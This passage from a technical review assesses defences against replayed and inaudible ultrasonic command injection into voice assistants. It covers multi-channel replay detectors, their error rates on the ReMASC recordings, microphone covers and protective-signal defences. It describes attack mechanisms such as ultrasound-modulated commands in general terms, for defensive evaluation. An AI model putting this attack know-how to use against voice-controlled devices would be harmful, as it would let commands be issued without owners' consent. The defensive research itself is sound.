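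| Total | | 55 | 9,240 | 45,472 |

To make the replays, the researchers also recorded each person at close range with an iPod and a professional recorder, and added synthetic speech. They played these recordings through two loudspeakers, a pair of headphones, an iPod and the minivan's audio system.

The totals make the set look larger than it is because each array's copy of a command counts as a separate recording, so one spoken sentence can count four times. Nearly everyone took part in only one environment, so the results for the lounge, for example, depend on about ten people's voices.

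Gong and colleagues first tested a standard single-channel detector trained on an older set of replays made close to the microphone. Its equal error rate rose from 23.9% on that set's own test recordings to between 39.6% and 49.0% on ReMASC, close to the 50% expected by chance.

### Detectors that learn how to combine the channels

A conventional beamformer tries to make speech clearer. In doing so, it may remove the noise and high frequencies that would give a loudspeaker away. Gong, Yang and Poellabauer (2020), in *Detecting Replay Attacks Using Multi-Channel Audio*, therefore trained the beamformer and the detector together, so that the network could keep whatever helped it recognise a replay. For channels *x*ᵢ, the network computes

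*y*(*t*) = Σᵢ Σₙ *h*ᵢ(*n*) · *x*ᵢ(*t* − *n*)

where the filters *h*ᵢ can delay, strengthen or weaken each channel before the network adds them. It does this with 64 different sets of filters and passes the results to further layers, which classify the command from its first second. Half a second and a second and a half both gave more errors.

The researchers trained the network on 23,506 recordings and tested it on 16,280 from other people. The two sets together contain 8,449 genuine and 31,337 replayed recordings, fewer than the totals published in 2019. The training set has 40 speaker labels and the test set has 11, with all the synthetic voices counted as one speaker.

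M-ALRAD, which Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection using an Adaptive Learnable Beamformer*, introduced, works on spectrograms instead of waveforms. It computes

*Y*(*t*, *f*) = Σᵢ *W*ᵢ(*t*, *f*) · *X*ᵢ(*t*, *f*)

where *X*ᵢ is the spectrogram of channel *i*, including its phase. A small network chooses the weights *W*ᵢ afresh for each recording, so the beamformer can adapt to the position of the source and the noise in the room. A second network then classifies the combined spectrogram. During training, a penalty discourages large weights and another discourages the network from treating the channels alike.

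Neri and Virtanen's other detector, from 2026, makes an acoustic map for each of four frequency bands, showing how much sound arrives from each direction. The network that processes the maps has about 6,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 300,000 for M-ALRAD and a million for the 2020 detector.

All three detectors use the same division of speakers, so their equal error rates are comparable:

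| Detector | 2 microphones | 4 microphones | 6 microphones | 7 microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 network, one channel | 16.6% | 23.7% | 23.7% | 27.5% |
| 2020 network, all channels | 14.9% | 15.4% | 16.5% | 19.8% |
| M-ALRAD, one channel | 5.5% | 11.9% | 19.5% | 21.7% |
| M-ALRAD, all channels | 5.2% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| Acoustic maps | 21.6% | 19.9% | 10.1% | 19.7% |

The 2020 results are good evidence that differences between channels help. When Gong and colleagues fed copies of one channel into every input, the network kept the same number of parameters but did about as badly as with one channel. Most of the benefit came from the first few microphones. On the seven-microphone array, the error rate fell from 27.5% with one microphone to 21.5% with two and 19.8% with all seven.

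M-ALRAD's results are more mixed. Extra channels roughly halved its error rate on the six-microphone array and cut it by a third on the seven-microphone one. On the two smaller arrays, the gain was no larger than the variation between training runs. M-ALRAD with a single channel also did better on those two arrays than the 2020 network did with all channels, so a better classifier helped more there than extra microphones.

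The acoustic maps matched M-ALRAD on the six-microphone array with a fiftieth of the parameters. They did worst with two microphones, probably because a single pair can measure only one angle.

### Why the 5.2% is doubtful

M-ALRAD's lowest error rate comes from the array with the fewest microphones. A hardware fault during the recording sessions left that array with no genuine commands from the study room, only replays. A detector could classify those replays correctly just by recognising the room.

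The recordings from the other arrays also differ in their mix of environments, positions, and genuine and replayed commands, as Yamaguchi, Shiota and Tawara (2026) found in *Evaluation Framework for Multi-Channel Spoofing Detection Through Redesign of the ReMASC Corpus*. In the study room, some positions occur only in the training data or only in the test data. If a detector fails there, nobody can tell whether the new voice or the new position caused the error.

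Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 2,017 genuine and 5,005 replayed recordings for each of the three larger arrays, so that the recording conditions matched. The arrays still differed in accuracy, and the researchers attribute the differences to the arrays themselves. They left out the two-microphone array because some of its recordings were missing, so their result doesn't show how much of the 5.2% is due to the fault.

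The small number of test speakers adds further uncertainty. Neri and Virtanen give a margin of about one to two percentage points for M-ALRAD, but they calculated it by training the network five times on the same data. It doesn't include the effect of choosing a different 11 speakers.

### Environments missing from the training data

To test M-ALRAD in new surroundings, Neri and Virtanen trained it on three of the environments and tested it on the fourth. They later did the same with acoustic maps. These are the equal error rates, averaged over the arrays:

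| Test environment | M-ALRAD, environment in training | M-ALRAD, environment new | Acoustic maps, environment in training | Acoustic maps, environment new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaza | 8.1% | 13.8% | 13.9% | 27.1% |
| Study room | 5.8% | 20.3% | 19.2% | 41.6% |
| Lounge | 7.5% | 15.1% | 11.9% | 28.3% |
| Minivan | 14.0% | 24.2% | 21.7% | 43.2% |

M-ALRAD's errors increased by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5. It still did better than several earlier detectors, whose error rates were at or near 50% in the minivan. A living room probably resembles the study room or the lounge more than the other two environments. At the error rates for those two rooms, M-ALRAD would block three or four genuine commands a day in a household that gives 20.

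Detection using acoustic maps, which contain only spatial evidence, had an average error rate of 35% in new environments, about the same as the 36% for the single-channel detector that Gong and colleagues trained on ReMASC in 2019. Neri and Virtanen explain that the maps, like spectra, change with the room's shape and echoes.

### Retraining in each new environment

A manufacturer could retrain a detector whenever it is used in new surroundings, but might not be able to keep the earlier recordings because voices are personal data. *Domain-Incremental Learning for Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection* (Neri, 2026) tested this kind of retraining with M-ALRAD and the four-microphone array, using all 24 possible orders of the four environments.

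With ordinary retraining, the detector forgot much of what it had learned. By the end, the error rate in earlier environments was 18.8 percentage points above its previous best, and the average over all four was 24.1%. Neri then tried three remedies:

- **Protecting important parameters.** This method discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most in earlier environments. It reduced the increase to 10.2 points, but the detector learned new environments less well. The final average was 23.6%, too close to ordinary retraining to count as an improvement.
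- **Restricting the direction of each change.** This made no measurable difference.
- **Adding a beamformer for each environment.** The detector averages the results from all its beamformers. This lowered the final average to 23.1%, a small but statistically significant gain.

The order of the environments affected average error more than the method did. The error was 19% to 21% when the lounge came last and 28% to 33% when the minivan came last.

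Forgetting is less of a problem for a speaker that stays in one place. In the last environment, ordinary retraining gave an error rate 4.3 points lower than training on all four environments together. The larger obstacle for a household is that retraining needs labelled examples of both genuine and replayed commands from the new room, and few owners will want to record and replay their own commands to provide them.

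### A different microphone array

Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Impact of Microphone Array Mismatches to Learning-based Replay Speech Detection*, examined the effect of changing only the microphones. They trained M-ALRAD on one to four microphones from one array and tested it on the same number from another. All the recordings came from the study room, and they excluded the two-microphone array because of its missing data.

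Detectors often did no better than chance on a new array. With a single microphone, some error rates were above 50%, meaning that sounds the detector had learned to associate with replay were now more common in live speech. Switching to another microphone on the same array caused fewer errors than switching arrays. Using more channels helped only somewhat, although a detector trained on the four-microphone array did better than chance when tested on four of the six microphones in the other array.

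Microphone layout is only part of the problem. Even within the six-microphone array, the average spectrum peaked at different frequencies from one microphone to the next. The seven-microphone array also recorded only 16,000 samples a second, compared with 44,100 for the others, so its recordings lacked the higher frequencies.

The researchers then trained the detector further on 30 seconds to 50 minutes of recordings from the new array. About ten minutes was enough for it to match a detector trained on that array alone. Ten minutes is 200 to 300 commands, including replays, if each command lasts two to three seconds.

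This is modest work for a manufacturer, who could do it once for each model because every unit has the same layout. It wouldn't solve the problem of new rooms, however. The extra recordings came from the same room as the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether ten minutes would be enough if both the array and the room changed.

### Is ArrayID better than M-ALRAD?

ArrayID's 97.78% on part of ReMASC is not directly comparable with M-ALRAD's equal error rates of 10.4% and 14.2% on the two circular arrays, because the figures measure different things.

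ArrayID reports accuracy, which depends on the mix of genuine and replayed recordings and doesn't show how many of the errors were blocked genuine commands. Meng and colleagues used 12,023 recordings from the core set, the part of ReMASC intended for training, in which about 73% of recordings are replays. An accuracy of 97.78% means about 267 errors. If the recordings from the circular arrays have the same mix as the whole core set, the false rejection rate could be anywhere from zero, if every error was an accepted replay, to about 8%, if every error was a blocked genuine command.

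The choice of speakers matters more. The core set contains 40 speakers, and the paper doesn't say how Meng and colleagues divided their recordings between training and testing. If they put the same people in both, as in their main test, ArrayID was tested on people it had been trained on, while M-ALRAD was tested only on new ones. New users lowered ArrayID's accuracy so much that this difference alone could account for most of the gap.

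These results therefore can't rank the two detectors.

### Simulated recordings

ReMASC is still the only public set of real multi-channel replay recordings, so its 50 people and four development kits strongly influence research in this field. Recording more is slow and expensive. Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection*, tried to generate training data by computer instead.

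Their simulation follows a replay through two rooms. An attacker first records the victim in one room, then plays the recording in another. In the notation of the first section, with separate air factors *A*₁ and *A*₂ for the two rooms, the device receives

*y* = *A*₂ · *L* · *A*₁ · *M* · *x*

A genuine command passes through only one room. The replay therefore has two sets of echoes, as well as the loudspeaker's factor *L*.

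The researchers combined echo-free recordings of 107 people with measurements of how human talkers and four loudspeakers spread sound. They simulated these sources in rooms 3 to 6 metres across, with various wall materials and background noise levels. This produced 4,280 two-second recordings, half of them genuine, for each of the four ReMASC arrays. They also gave M-ALRAD the phase differences between neighbouring microphones, which its beamformer might otherwise discard.

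On simulated recordings of new people, versions of the detector had equal error rates of 8.3% to 14.4%. On real ReMASC recordings, most results were near chance, and only 11 of 45 combinations of detector, array and environment had equal error rates below 40%. The lowest rate was 19.2%, plus or minus nearly nine percentage points, for the six-microphone array in the lounge.

Every version failed in the study room. Neri and Virtanen think this was mainly because their simulated talkers were always within 10 degrees of straight ahead, while the real ones spoke from many directions. They plan to simulate a wider range of positions, which should show whether they are right.

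Phase differences carried over from simulation to real recordings better than loudness did. Adding phase differences lowered the average error rate on the plaza from 53.6% to 46.1%, while adding the loudness of each channel raised it slightly. Phase depends mainly on the geometry of the source and the microphones, which a computer can calculate more accurately than the sound of a real room. But 46.1% is still close to chance, and the detector trained on real recordings from the other three environments had an error rate of 13.8% there. Neri and Virtanen didn't test whether adding simulated data to real recordings would help.

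### What the errors mean in a home

Genuine commands greatly outnumber injected ones, so most alarms are false even when the false rejection rate is low. Nobody knows how common injection is in homes, but if one command in 10,000 were injected, a household that gives 20 commands a day would face one attack about every 16 months.

The table shows what happens at different error rates. For the last three rows, it assumes that the detector uses the threshold where the two error rates are equal:

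| False rejection rate | Where the rate comes from | Genuine commands blocked | False alarms for each attack | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39% | ArrayID, designers' own recordings | One in 13 days | 39 | 2.5% |
| 5.2% | M-ALRAD, two microphones | One a day | 520 | 0.2% |
| 10% | M-ALRAD, average over the arrays | Two a day | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 24.2% | M-ALRAD, new to the minivan | Five a day | 2,420 | 0.03% |

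Even in the first row, an owner who gets an alarm should assume that the detector has made a mistake.

A more lenient threshold would block fewer genuine commands but let through more injected ones, and the equal error rate doesn't measure how many more. If two detectors with an equal error rate of 10% were both set to reject 1% of genuine commands, one might catch 70% of replays and the other only 30%.

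VAuth and Speaker-Sonar suggest limiting the check to sensitive commands, which reduces the inconvenience without changing the threshold. If a household unlocks a door or buys something by voice once a day, a false rejection rate of 10% means one blocked command every ten days on average.

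## What consumer devices contain, what software can read, and what extra hardware costs

Zhang and colleagues say that EarArray needs no extra hardware, and Meng and colleagues say the same of ArrayID. Neither group tested its detector on a consumer device. Zhang's group built two microphone arrays of its own, and Meng's group used development boards. In *SUAD*, a paper on ultrasound injection and a defence against it, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) list both detectors among those that "require dedicated hardware support".

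These descriptions conflict because many products contain enough microphones, but their makers keep the separate channels to themselves.

### Microphones in phones and speakers

Zhang and colleagues listed the microphones in popular devices of around 2020:

| Device | Microphones | Position |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 7, 8, X and XR, Huawei Mate 9 | 4 | Several faces |
| iPhone 11, Huawei Mate 10, Samsung Note 10 Plus and S20 Ultra | 3 | Several faces |
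| Huawei P40 Pro, Samsung Note8 | 2 | Different faces |
| iPad Pro | 5 | Several faces |
| MacBook Pro | 3 | Several faces |
| AirPods Pro | 1 in each earbud | One on each side of the head |
| Amazon Echo | 7 | Top surface |
| Tmall Genie, Xiaomi speaker, DingDong mini2 | 6 | Top surface |
| Google Home | 2 | Top surface |

EarArray needs at least three microphones, which nine of the 11 phones and four of the five smart speakers have. The microphones' positions also matter, because the detector relies on the device's body shielding some of them from ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues advise makers to place the microphones in different planes. They say most smart speakers, including the Echo, already have this layout, but their own table contradicts that claim. Moving the microphones would require redesigning the product rather than just updating its software.

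ArrayID needs a different layout, with at least four microphones evenly spaced around a circle. Many smart speakers have this layout but phones do not, so neither detector works on every device with enough microphones.

The microphone counts are uncertain. Meng and colleagues give the third-generation Echo six microphones, while another paper gives seven. The two papers may describe different models, or one may leave out a microphone in the centre of the ring.

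The general arrangement had changed little by 2025. That year, Ning and colleagues tested MetaGuardian, their passive microphone cover, on newer products such as the iPhone 16 Pro and the fifth-generation Echo Dot. They describe phones as recording speech mainly through a microphone at the bottom, and smart speakers as having a circle of microphones on top.

### What software can record

In 2020, apps could read fewer channels than phones had microphones. Zhang and colleagues reported that Apple's mobile devices offered no stereo recording before the iPhone XS, and that the XS recorded stereo only in videos. Most Android devices let an app record at most two channels from the built-in microphones. That was enough for CaField, which needs two channels, but not for EarArray, which needs three. These limits may have changed since, because phone makers revise recording functions in software updates.

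The phone's own assistant was in a better position. Zhang and colleagues point out that Siri and its competitors already use several built-in microphones, so the separate channels exist inside the system.

Smart speakers have stayed more closed. Meng and colleagues attribute this to privacy and commercial concerns. Ning and colleagues attribute it to security, and in 2025 they still listed the speakers of four large makers as closed. Caution is reasonable because raw multi-channel audio can reveal where people are in a room as well as what they say.

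Development boards are an imperfect substitute for commercial speakers. Meng and colleagues used one board with eight microphones on a circle of 5.4 cm radius and another with six on a circle of 4.7 cm radius. Both are close in size to commercial speakers, so they expected their results to carry over "without any notable alterations". However, Neri and Virtanen later found that a detector trained on one array often did no better than chance on another until they retrained it. A maker would probably have to collect new recordings for each speaker model.

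### Who could install a detector

A device's maker can read every channel and block a command before the assistant acts on it. The maker can use any of the passive detectors, provided the microphones are in suitable places.

An app developer can analyse only the sound that the app records. A banking app could use a single-channel detector such as Void to check a voice login. It couldn't stop Siri from obeying a false command, because it has no control over Siri. Most published detectors are designed to protect voice assistants, so permission to record sound isn't enough to deploy them.

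A user can add something outside the device, such as a cover over the microphone. A wearable sensor helps only if the assistant checks the sensor's reading before acting on a command, which again depends on the maker.

Ning and colleagues rate five software detectors, including EarArray, LipRead and VoShield, as unable to defend closed devices. That is a fair description for users and outside developers, but not for the company that closed the device.

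### Processing, power and enrolment

On a desktop computer, ArrayID takes 0.12 seconds to process six channels and 0.38 seconds to process eight. Both times exceed what the engineers consulted for Void would typically accept, and a smart speaker's processor would probably be slower. The processing time more than triples even though eight channels contain only a third more data than six. EarArray's three features should need less computing, but EarArray processed its recordings afterwards on a computer, so its tests don't show how quickly a smart speaker could process them.

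If ArrayID ran in the cloud, as its designers suggest, the amount of data would depend on what the speaker sends:

| What the speaker sends for a 3-second command | Size, uncompressed |
|---|---|
| One channel at 16,000 samples a second | 0.1 MB |
| Six channels at 48,000 samples a second | 1.7 MB |
| ArrayID's features | About 100 numbers |

Sending six raw channels as the user speaks takes 4.6 megabits a second, which is more than some home connections can upload. It also gives the company a more detailed recording of the room. Sending only the features avoids both problems, but the device then has to calculate them.

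Defences that emit sound have to run continuously, because an injected command can arrive at any time, whereas a passive detector can run only when someone gives a command. The extra power use matters little for a plugged-in speaker but more for a phone. For example, a defence that drew 0.1 watts all day would use 2.4 watt-hours, about a sixth of a 15 watt-hour phone battery.

Enrolment is a smaller burden. ArrayID can work with less than three minutes of a user's speech. Meng and colleagues suggest collecting it during ordinary use and updating the detector while the smart speaker is idle, but they warn that an attacker might corrupt a detector that retrains automatically. LipRead and MicGuard need no recordings from the user.

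### Microphones that reject ultrasound

Manufacturers could deal with ultrasound more directly by changing the hardware. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on ultrasound injection, proposes two ways to do this. The first is a microphone that doesn't respond above 20 kHz. The paper reports that the iPhone 6 Plus microphone resisted inaudible commands well, so a mass-produced device can offer some protection, whether or not Apple intended it.

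The second is an extra circuit placed before the microphone's low-pass filter. At that point, the signal still contains the original ultrasound as well as the speech recovered from it. For a command *m*(*t*) on a carrier of frequency *f*, the ultrasonic part is

*v*(*t*) = *A* · *m*(*t*) · cos(2π*f t*) + cos(2π*f t*)

where *A* is the strength of the command relative to the carrier. The circuit would:

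1. detect the ultrasonic signal
2. shift it down in frequency to obtain *A* · *m*(*t*)
3. adjust its strength to match the speech in the recording
4. subtract it

Ordinary speech should survive because it doesn't resemble any ultrasonic noise present. An app can't do this because the filter removes the ultrasound before software receives the recording.

Roy, Shen and colleagues note that one extra ultrasound microphone would be enough if makers were free to change the hardware. Because makers are not free to do so, the researchers designed LipRead to look for traces of injection in ordinary recordings.

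### Cancelling ultrasound from outside the device

*Canceling Inaudible Voice Commands Against Voice Control Systems* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that puts the extra equipment outside the microphone. A transmitter sends out a "guard" signal to help detect and capture an ultrasonic command, and the system then emits inverted ultrasound to cancel it. The assistant can keep working during an attack, whereas many detectors would switch it off.

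Ning and colleagues put the success rates of this system and two other hardware defences above 90%. They object that this system needs an additional array of loudspeakers, and describe such equipment as bulky and power-hungry.

They were promoting a rival product, and their comparison gives only yes-or-no ratings, with no measurements of size or power. Still, the objection is plausible for a phone, because people are unlikely to want to carry a loudspeaker array around with it. It is weaker for a smart speaker that stays on a shelf beside a power socket.

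Zhang and colleagues also warn that constant ultrasound can cause hearing loss, nausea and headaches, citing a study of people exposed to ultrasound at work and a 1982 World Health Organization report. These sources justify checking how loud the transmitter is, but they don't show that this system is harmful.

### A printed cover for the microphone

MetaGuardian is a small resin cover with hollow chambers and no electronics, which the user fits over a microphone. It is made of an acoustic metamaterial, a structure whose shape controls how sound passes through it. A sound resonates in a narrow closed channel when the channel is a quarter of a wavelength long:

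*f* = *v* / (4*L*)

Here *v* is the speed of sound and *L* is the length of the channel. The cover uses this effect in two ways, and its material provides a third kind of protection:

- **Against ultrasound**, three chambers 2, 3.2 and 4.8 mm deep absorb sound between 16 and 40 kHz. The formula gives 43, 27 and 18 kHz for these depths, and the chambers' openings lower the figures somewhat. Placing the chambers 0.1 mm apart makes them interact, which widens the range that each one absorbs. The designers estimate that separate chambers would have to number about 13.
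- **Against commands hidden in music or other sound**, a folded channel 28.5 mm long resonates at about 3 kHz. It amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kHz, to distort the small changes that such commands rely on.
- **Against lasers**, the resin is opaque.

The phone version measures 40 by 25 by 15 mm and has side openings that let speech in. The speaker version measures 25 by 20 by 10 mm but covers only one microphone, so a speaker with six microphones needs six units.

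Ning and colleagues tested the covers on five phones and four smart speakers, making 30 attempts with each injection system. No ultrasonic command succeeded at the distances used in earlier attack studies, and the covers blocked more than 93% of them when the equipment was 0.5 metres away. The covers also blocked over 97% of hidden commands played from 0.1 metres.

The perfect scores are uncertain because an attack that fails in all 30 attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%. The researchers also counted every failed attack as a success for the cover, although some would have failed without it. They report that one ultrasonic attack works only half the time at its longest range.

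The paper's description of the filter is also inconsistent. In one passage, the chosen arrangement works only between 16 and 28 kHz, not up to 40 kHz. This may be a labelling mistake, since the covers also blocked commands at 40 kHz.

For the laser test, the researchers shone a 60-milliwatt laser pointer at the resin covers from five angles, and a light sensor behind the covers detected nothing. This tested whether the resin was opaque, but the researchers did not measure whether the covers stopped an injected command. Laser pointers usually emit visible light, so infrared would need a separate test.

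The cover seems to have little effect on ordinary use. Covered devices recognised every command, such as "Play music", given by twenty volunteers and a synthetic voice. This is reassuring because, in simulation, the phone version amplified sound near 2.8 kHz up to 79 times. But the test measured only software recognition, and a person on the other end of a phone call might notice the change in sound.

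The cover doesn't stop plain replay, because it has to let ordinary speech through and speech from a loudspeaker enters by the same openings. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't protect against electromagnetic injection either. They rate the cover as portable in their comparison, but list among the limitations that such designs are often bulky, heavy and unattractive.

They also warn that blocking 16 to 40 kHz can disable functions that use ultrasound, such as gesture recognition. It would also affect some other defences, including Speaker-Sonar, which listens for tones between 18 and 20.4 kHz, and 2MA and VoiceGesture, which use sounds at about 20 kHz. The paper's claim that the cover combines seamlessly with existing defences is therefore too broad.

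### How well the cover's designers judge software

Ning and colleagues argue that a physical cover is more reliable than software because microphones differ. To test this, they recorded one command 30 times on several devices and calculated LipRead's three measurements. The measurements differed between devices by 17%, 22% and 81%, and the score they made from them classified an injected command as genuine on three phones.

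This supports the concern that LipRead's traces depend on the microphone. But the test used only one command, and the combined score may not behave like LipRead's original boundary. The result also provides little evidence about EarArray, which compares loudness between channels. Ning and colleagues wrongly describe EarArray as comparing arrival times.

### A protective sound from the phone

The defence in *SUAD* needs no added parts. The phone's own loudspeaker continuously plays a quiet signal at 18 kHz, which disrupts ultrasonic commands but not ordinary speech.

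This defence uses a protective 18 kHz signal and the microphone's own distortion to disrupt an attack. If a command arrives on a 21 kHz carrier, the distortion mixes the two signals, and the protective one reappears around 21 − 18 = 3 kHz, where it interferes with the words. Without an attack, there is no second ultrasonic signal to mix with, so the protective signal stays at 18 kHz, where it hardly affects speech recognition.

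Random noise might not disrupt the words enough, so Liu, Zhu and colleagues used a speech recogniser to shape the signal. They adjusted it repeatedly until the recogniser got more than 70% of the characters in a command wrong. They also varied the command's starting time and carrier frequency as they adjusted the signal, because neither can be known in advance.

The researchers tested the defence on six phones, including an iPhone 13, a Samsung S24 and a Pixel 3. It blocked over 98% of commands from each of three ultrasonic methods at 50 cm. In an earlier test without the defence, two of these methods had succeeded every time at that distance, so the defence probably accounts for most of the blocking. It also worked more than 98% of the time at every carrier frequency they tried, which is slightly surprising because the frequency of the interference depends on the carrier.

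To check ordinary use, the researchers played spoken wake phrases 100 times while the defence and an attack were both running, and found no loss of recognition. They did not test the longer requests that users make after waking the assistant.

The paper calls the defence low-power because the loudspeaker is close to the microphone, but it gives no power measurement. Many children and pets can hear an 18 kHz sound. The defence works only against ultrasound, so it would not stop attacks that use replayed speech, light or electromagnetic signals.

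### Equipment and cost by method

Researchers often call their methods cheap without giving a price. MetaGuardian's designers, for example, describe their resin printing as low-cost and offer the design files for download, but state no cost per cover. The table therefore lists what someone would have to buy:

| Method | Equipment | Working or tested distance | Who could install it | What to buy |
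|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Sonar | Array and a loudspeaker that reaches 20.4 kHz | User within 2 m | Maker | Nothing, if the speaker has both |
| 2MA | Array and the user's phone | Same room | Maker, with a phone app | Nothing for phone owners |
| EarArray | Three or more microphones, ideally on several faces | Ultrasound source up to 3 m away | Maker | Nothing, if the layout is suitable |
| CaField | Two microphones on a phone | Arm's reach | Maker, or an app for its own recordings | Nothing |
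| ArrayID | Ring of four or more microphones | User up to 2.4 m away | Maker | Nothing, on a suitable speaker |
| VoShield | Square of four microphones | User up to 4 m away, with lower accuracy | Maker | Nothing, on a suitable speaker |
| Void | One microphone | Loudspeaker up to 2.6 m away | Maker, or an app for its own recordings | Nothing |
| MicGuard | One microphone | Injecting equipment up to 0.6 m away | Maker, or an app for its own recordings | Nothing |
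| VAuth, WearID | Wearable motion sensor | On the skin, or within 25 cm of the mouth | Maker and user together | A wearable, unless the user has one |
| VocalPrint | Millimetre-wave radar | In view of the throat | Maker and user together | A radar sensor |
| Lip synchrony | Camera | User within 1.5 m for Google's related feature | Maker | A device with a camera |
| Ultrasonic cancelling | Transmitter and loudspeaker array | Near the protected device | Not suited to closed devices, according to Ning and colleagues | The added equipment |
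| MetaGuardian | Resin cover | On the microphone | User | One printed cover per protected microphone |
| Defence in *SUAD* | The phone's loudspeaker | Tested against attacks from 0.5 m | Maker, possibly an app | Nothing |

A defence that uses existing hardware costs the buyer nothing extra, but the maker still has to write the software, collect training recordings and deal with complaints about blocked commands. These costs may be larger than the price of a microphone, though none of these experiments measured them.

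### Products on sale

No manufacturer appears to have said publicly that it uses one of these detectors in a product on sale. In 2022, Meng and colleagues expected that companies such as Amazon could easily add ArrayID to their systems in the near future. Companies don't always describe their security measures, so one may be using a similar detector.

*Causing a Voice Enabled Device to Defend Against Inaudible Signal Attacks* (Roy, Roy Choudhury and Al Hassanieh, 2022) is a US patent by three of LipRead's four designers. It is held by the University of Illinois rather than a device maker, so it isn't evidence that anyone sells the technology. The closest feature known to be in a product is Google's Look and Talk, which is meant for convenience rather than defence against injection.
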